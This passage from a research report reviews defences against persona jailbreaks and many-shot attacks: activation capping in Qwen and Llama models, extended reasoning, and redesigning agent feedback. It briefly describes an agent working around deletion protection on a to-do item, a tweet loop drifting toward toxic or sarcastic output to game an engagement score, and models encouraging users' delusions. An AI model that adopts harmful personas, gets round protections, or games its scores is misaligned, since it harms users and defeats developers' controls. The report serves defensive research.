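where h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation lies towards the Assistant end, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 10 and the activation lies at 7, the rule moves it up to 10. An activation at 12 stays where it is. Unlike steering with a constant vector, the rule does nothing while the model is behaving like the Assistant.

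They set τ at the 25th percentile of a large sample of answers, about where the average default answer lies, and applied the rule to 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%. Average performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence didn't fall.

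Without the cap, between 65% and 89% of these attacks succeeded on the models in the study. A 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26 to 35% succeeding (own calculation). Lu and colleagues also used the same jailbreaks and tests to choose the layers and the limit, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. Separate case studies replayed conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or withdrawal from other people, and the capped models gave more careful answers. These results are encouraging, but there are few of them, and the replays kept the user's original messages, though a real user would probably have responded differently to the new answers.

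The persona prompts mostly describe a character instead of giving examples, so this is good evidence that the axis matters for instructed roles, but it is little evidence about many-shot prompts. If many-shot prompts work mainly by copying, a capped model could keep its Assistant-like activations and still repeat an insult. Applying the cap to many-shot prompts and plotting the NLL would show whether it changes the starting level, the slope or neither.

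The four capability tests also don't measure the most likely drawback of capping, which is that it may weaken harmless roles as well as harmful ones. This matters to novelists and game designers, who want models to take on personas other than the Assistant. In one case study, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker of insider information, but it refused or suggested legal alternatives when asked for anything unethical.

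In the uncapped version of that conversation, Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's range after the user asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen then refused the next harmful request about half the time, having complied with all the earlier ones. Ordinary questions may therefore restore the Assistant persona without any intervention, although this evidence comes from a single conversation.

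Internal methods don't always separate the good effects of context from the bad ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tried adding vectors that represent the model's own text or the difference between user and assistant. At low strength, the vectors didn't stop many-shot attacks, and at high strength they also disrupted normal use of the context. These vectors marked authorship rather than character, so the failure doesn't refute the persona account, but it does suggest that the choice of vector matters a great deal.

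### Reasoning before answering

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, which could help in two ways. The model may use the reasoning to check the request against its instructions. The reasoning also puts new text between the question and the answer, which should disrupt copying much as the closing warning might. In the stock-trading takeovers described earlier, reasoning variants often recovered better from another agent's drift.

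Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer while under attack. Although the models had not been trained against the attacks, more reasoning lowered the success rate of many of them, often to nearly zero, with important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning mostly helps models that are already fairly robust. It brought little or no benefit to models without some initial robustness, even when the experimenters started the reply with text that followed the safety rules.

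The small models Wang and colleagues tested did worse with reasoning turned on. Under attack and without a defensive prompt, Qwen3-8B gave safe replies 75.6% of the time in its standard mode and 52.0% in its reasoning mode. Adding refusal examples to the role prompt lowered the standard mode's score by 1.9 points and the reasoning mode's by 13.2. The reason may be that a model that has already adopted a harmful role also reasons in that role, so more reasoning gives it more ways to justify complying. If so, reasoning is a good defence for a model with a strong prior for the Assistant, but does little to make up for the lack of one. These studies cover many kinds of attack, so they don't show how much reasoning helps against long runs of examples in particular.

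### Changing the feedback

These defences don't address an agent that does harm because the harm helps it complete its task. If a developer clears the history of the agent that tried to get round the protection on a to-do list item, the agent will try to delete the item again, receive the same error and have the same reason to look for a workaround. The developer would do better to explain in the error message that only the item's owner may remove the protection, and that leaving the item alone counts as finishing the task.

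In a loop that selects tweets, the program has to stop keeping toxic ones more often than mild ones. It could do this by subtracting a toxicity penalty from the engagement score. But a model that optimises will respond to whatever the new score measures, so if the toxicity classifier misses sarcasm, the tweets may become sarcastic. Removing the score would be safer, but it would also remove useful information, such as which of 77 labels a bank expects.

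New feedback is slow to help if the model is mainly copying. Suppose the context holds 50 toxic and 50 mild tweets, and the program now rejects every new toxic tweet. A model that only copies would have to write about 510 more tweets before the toxic share of the context fell to 10% (this report's own illustration, which ignores chance variation). Deleting 45 of the old toxic tweets would bring the share to about 9% immediately. But if the program keeps rewarding toxicity, deleting the old tweets only postpones the problem.

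Some protections work whatever causes the agent's behaviour. If software blocks the deletion of a protected item and the agent cannot override the block, the item is safe whether the agent is repeating an earlier command, acting out a character or pursuing a score. This approach only works for actions that software can recognise, so it can protect a to-do list much more easily than a user facing a contemptuous assistant.
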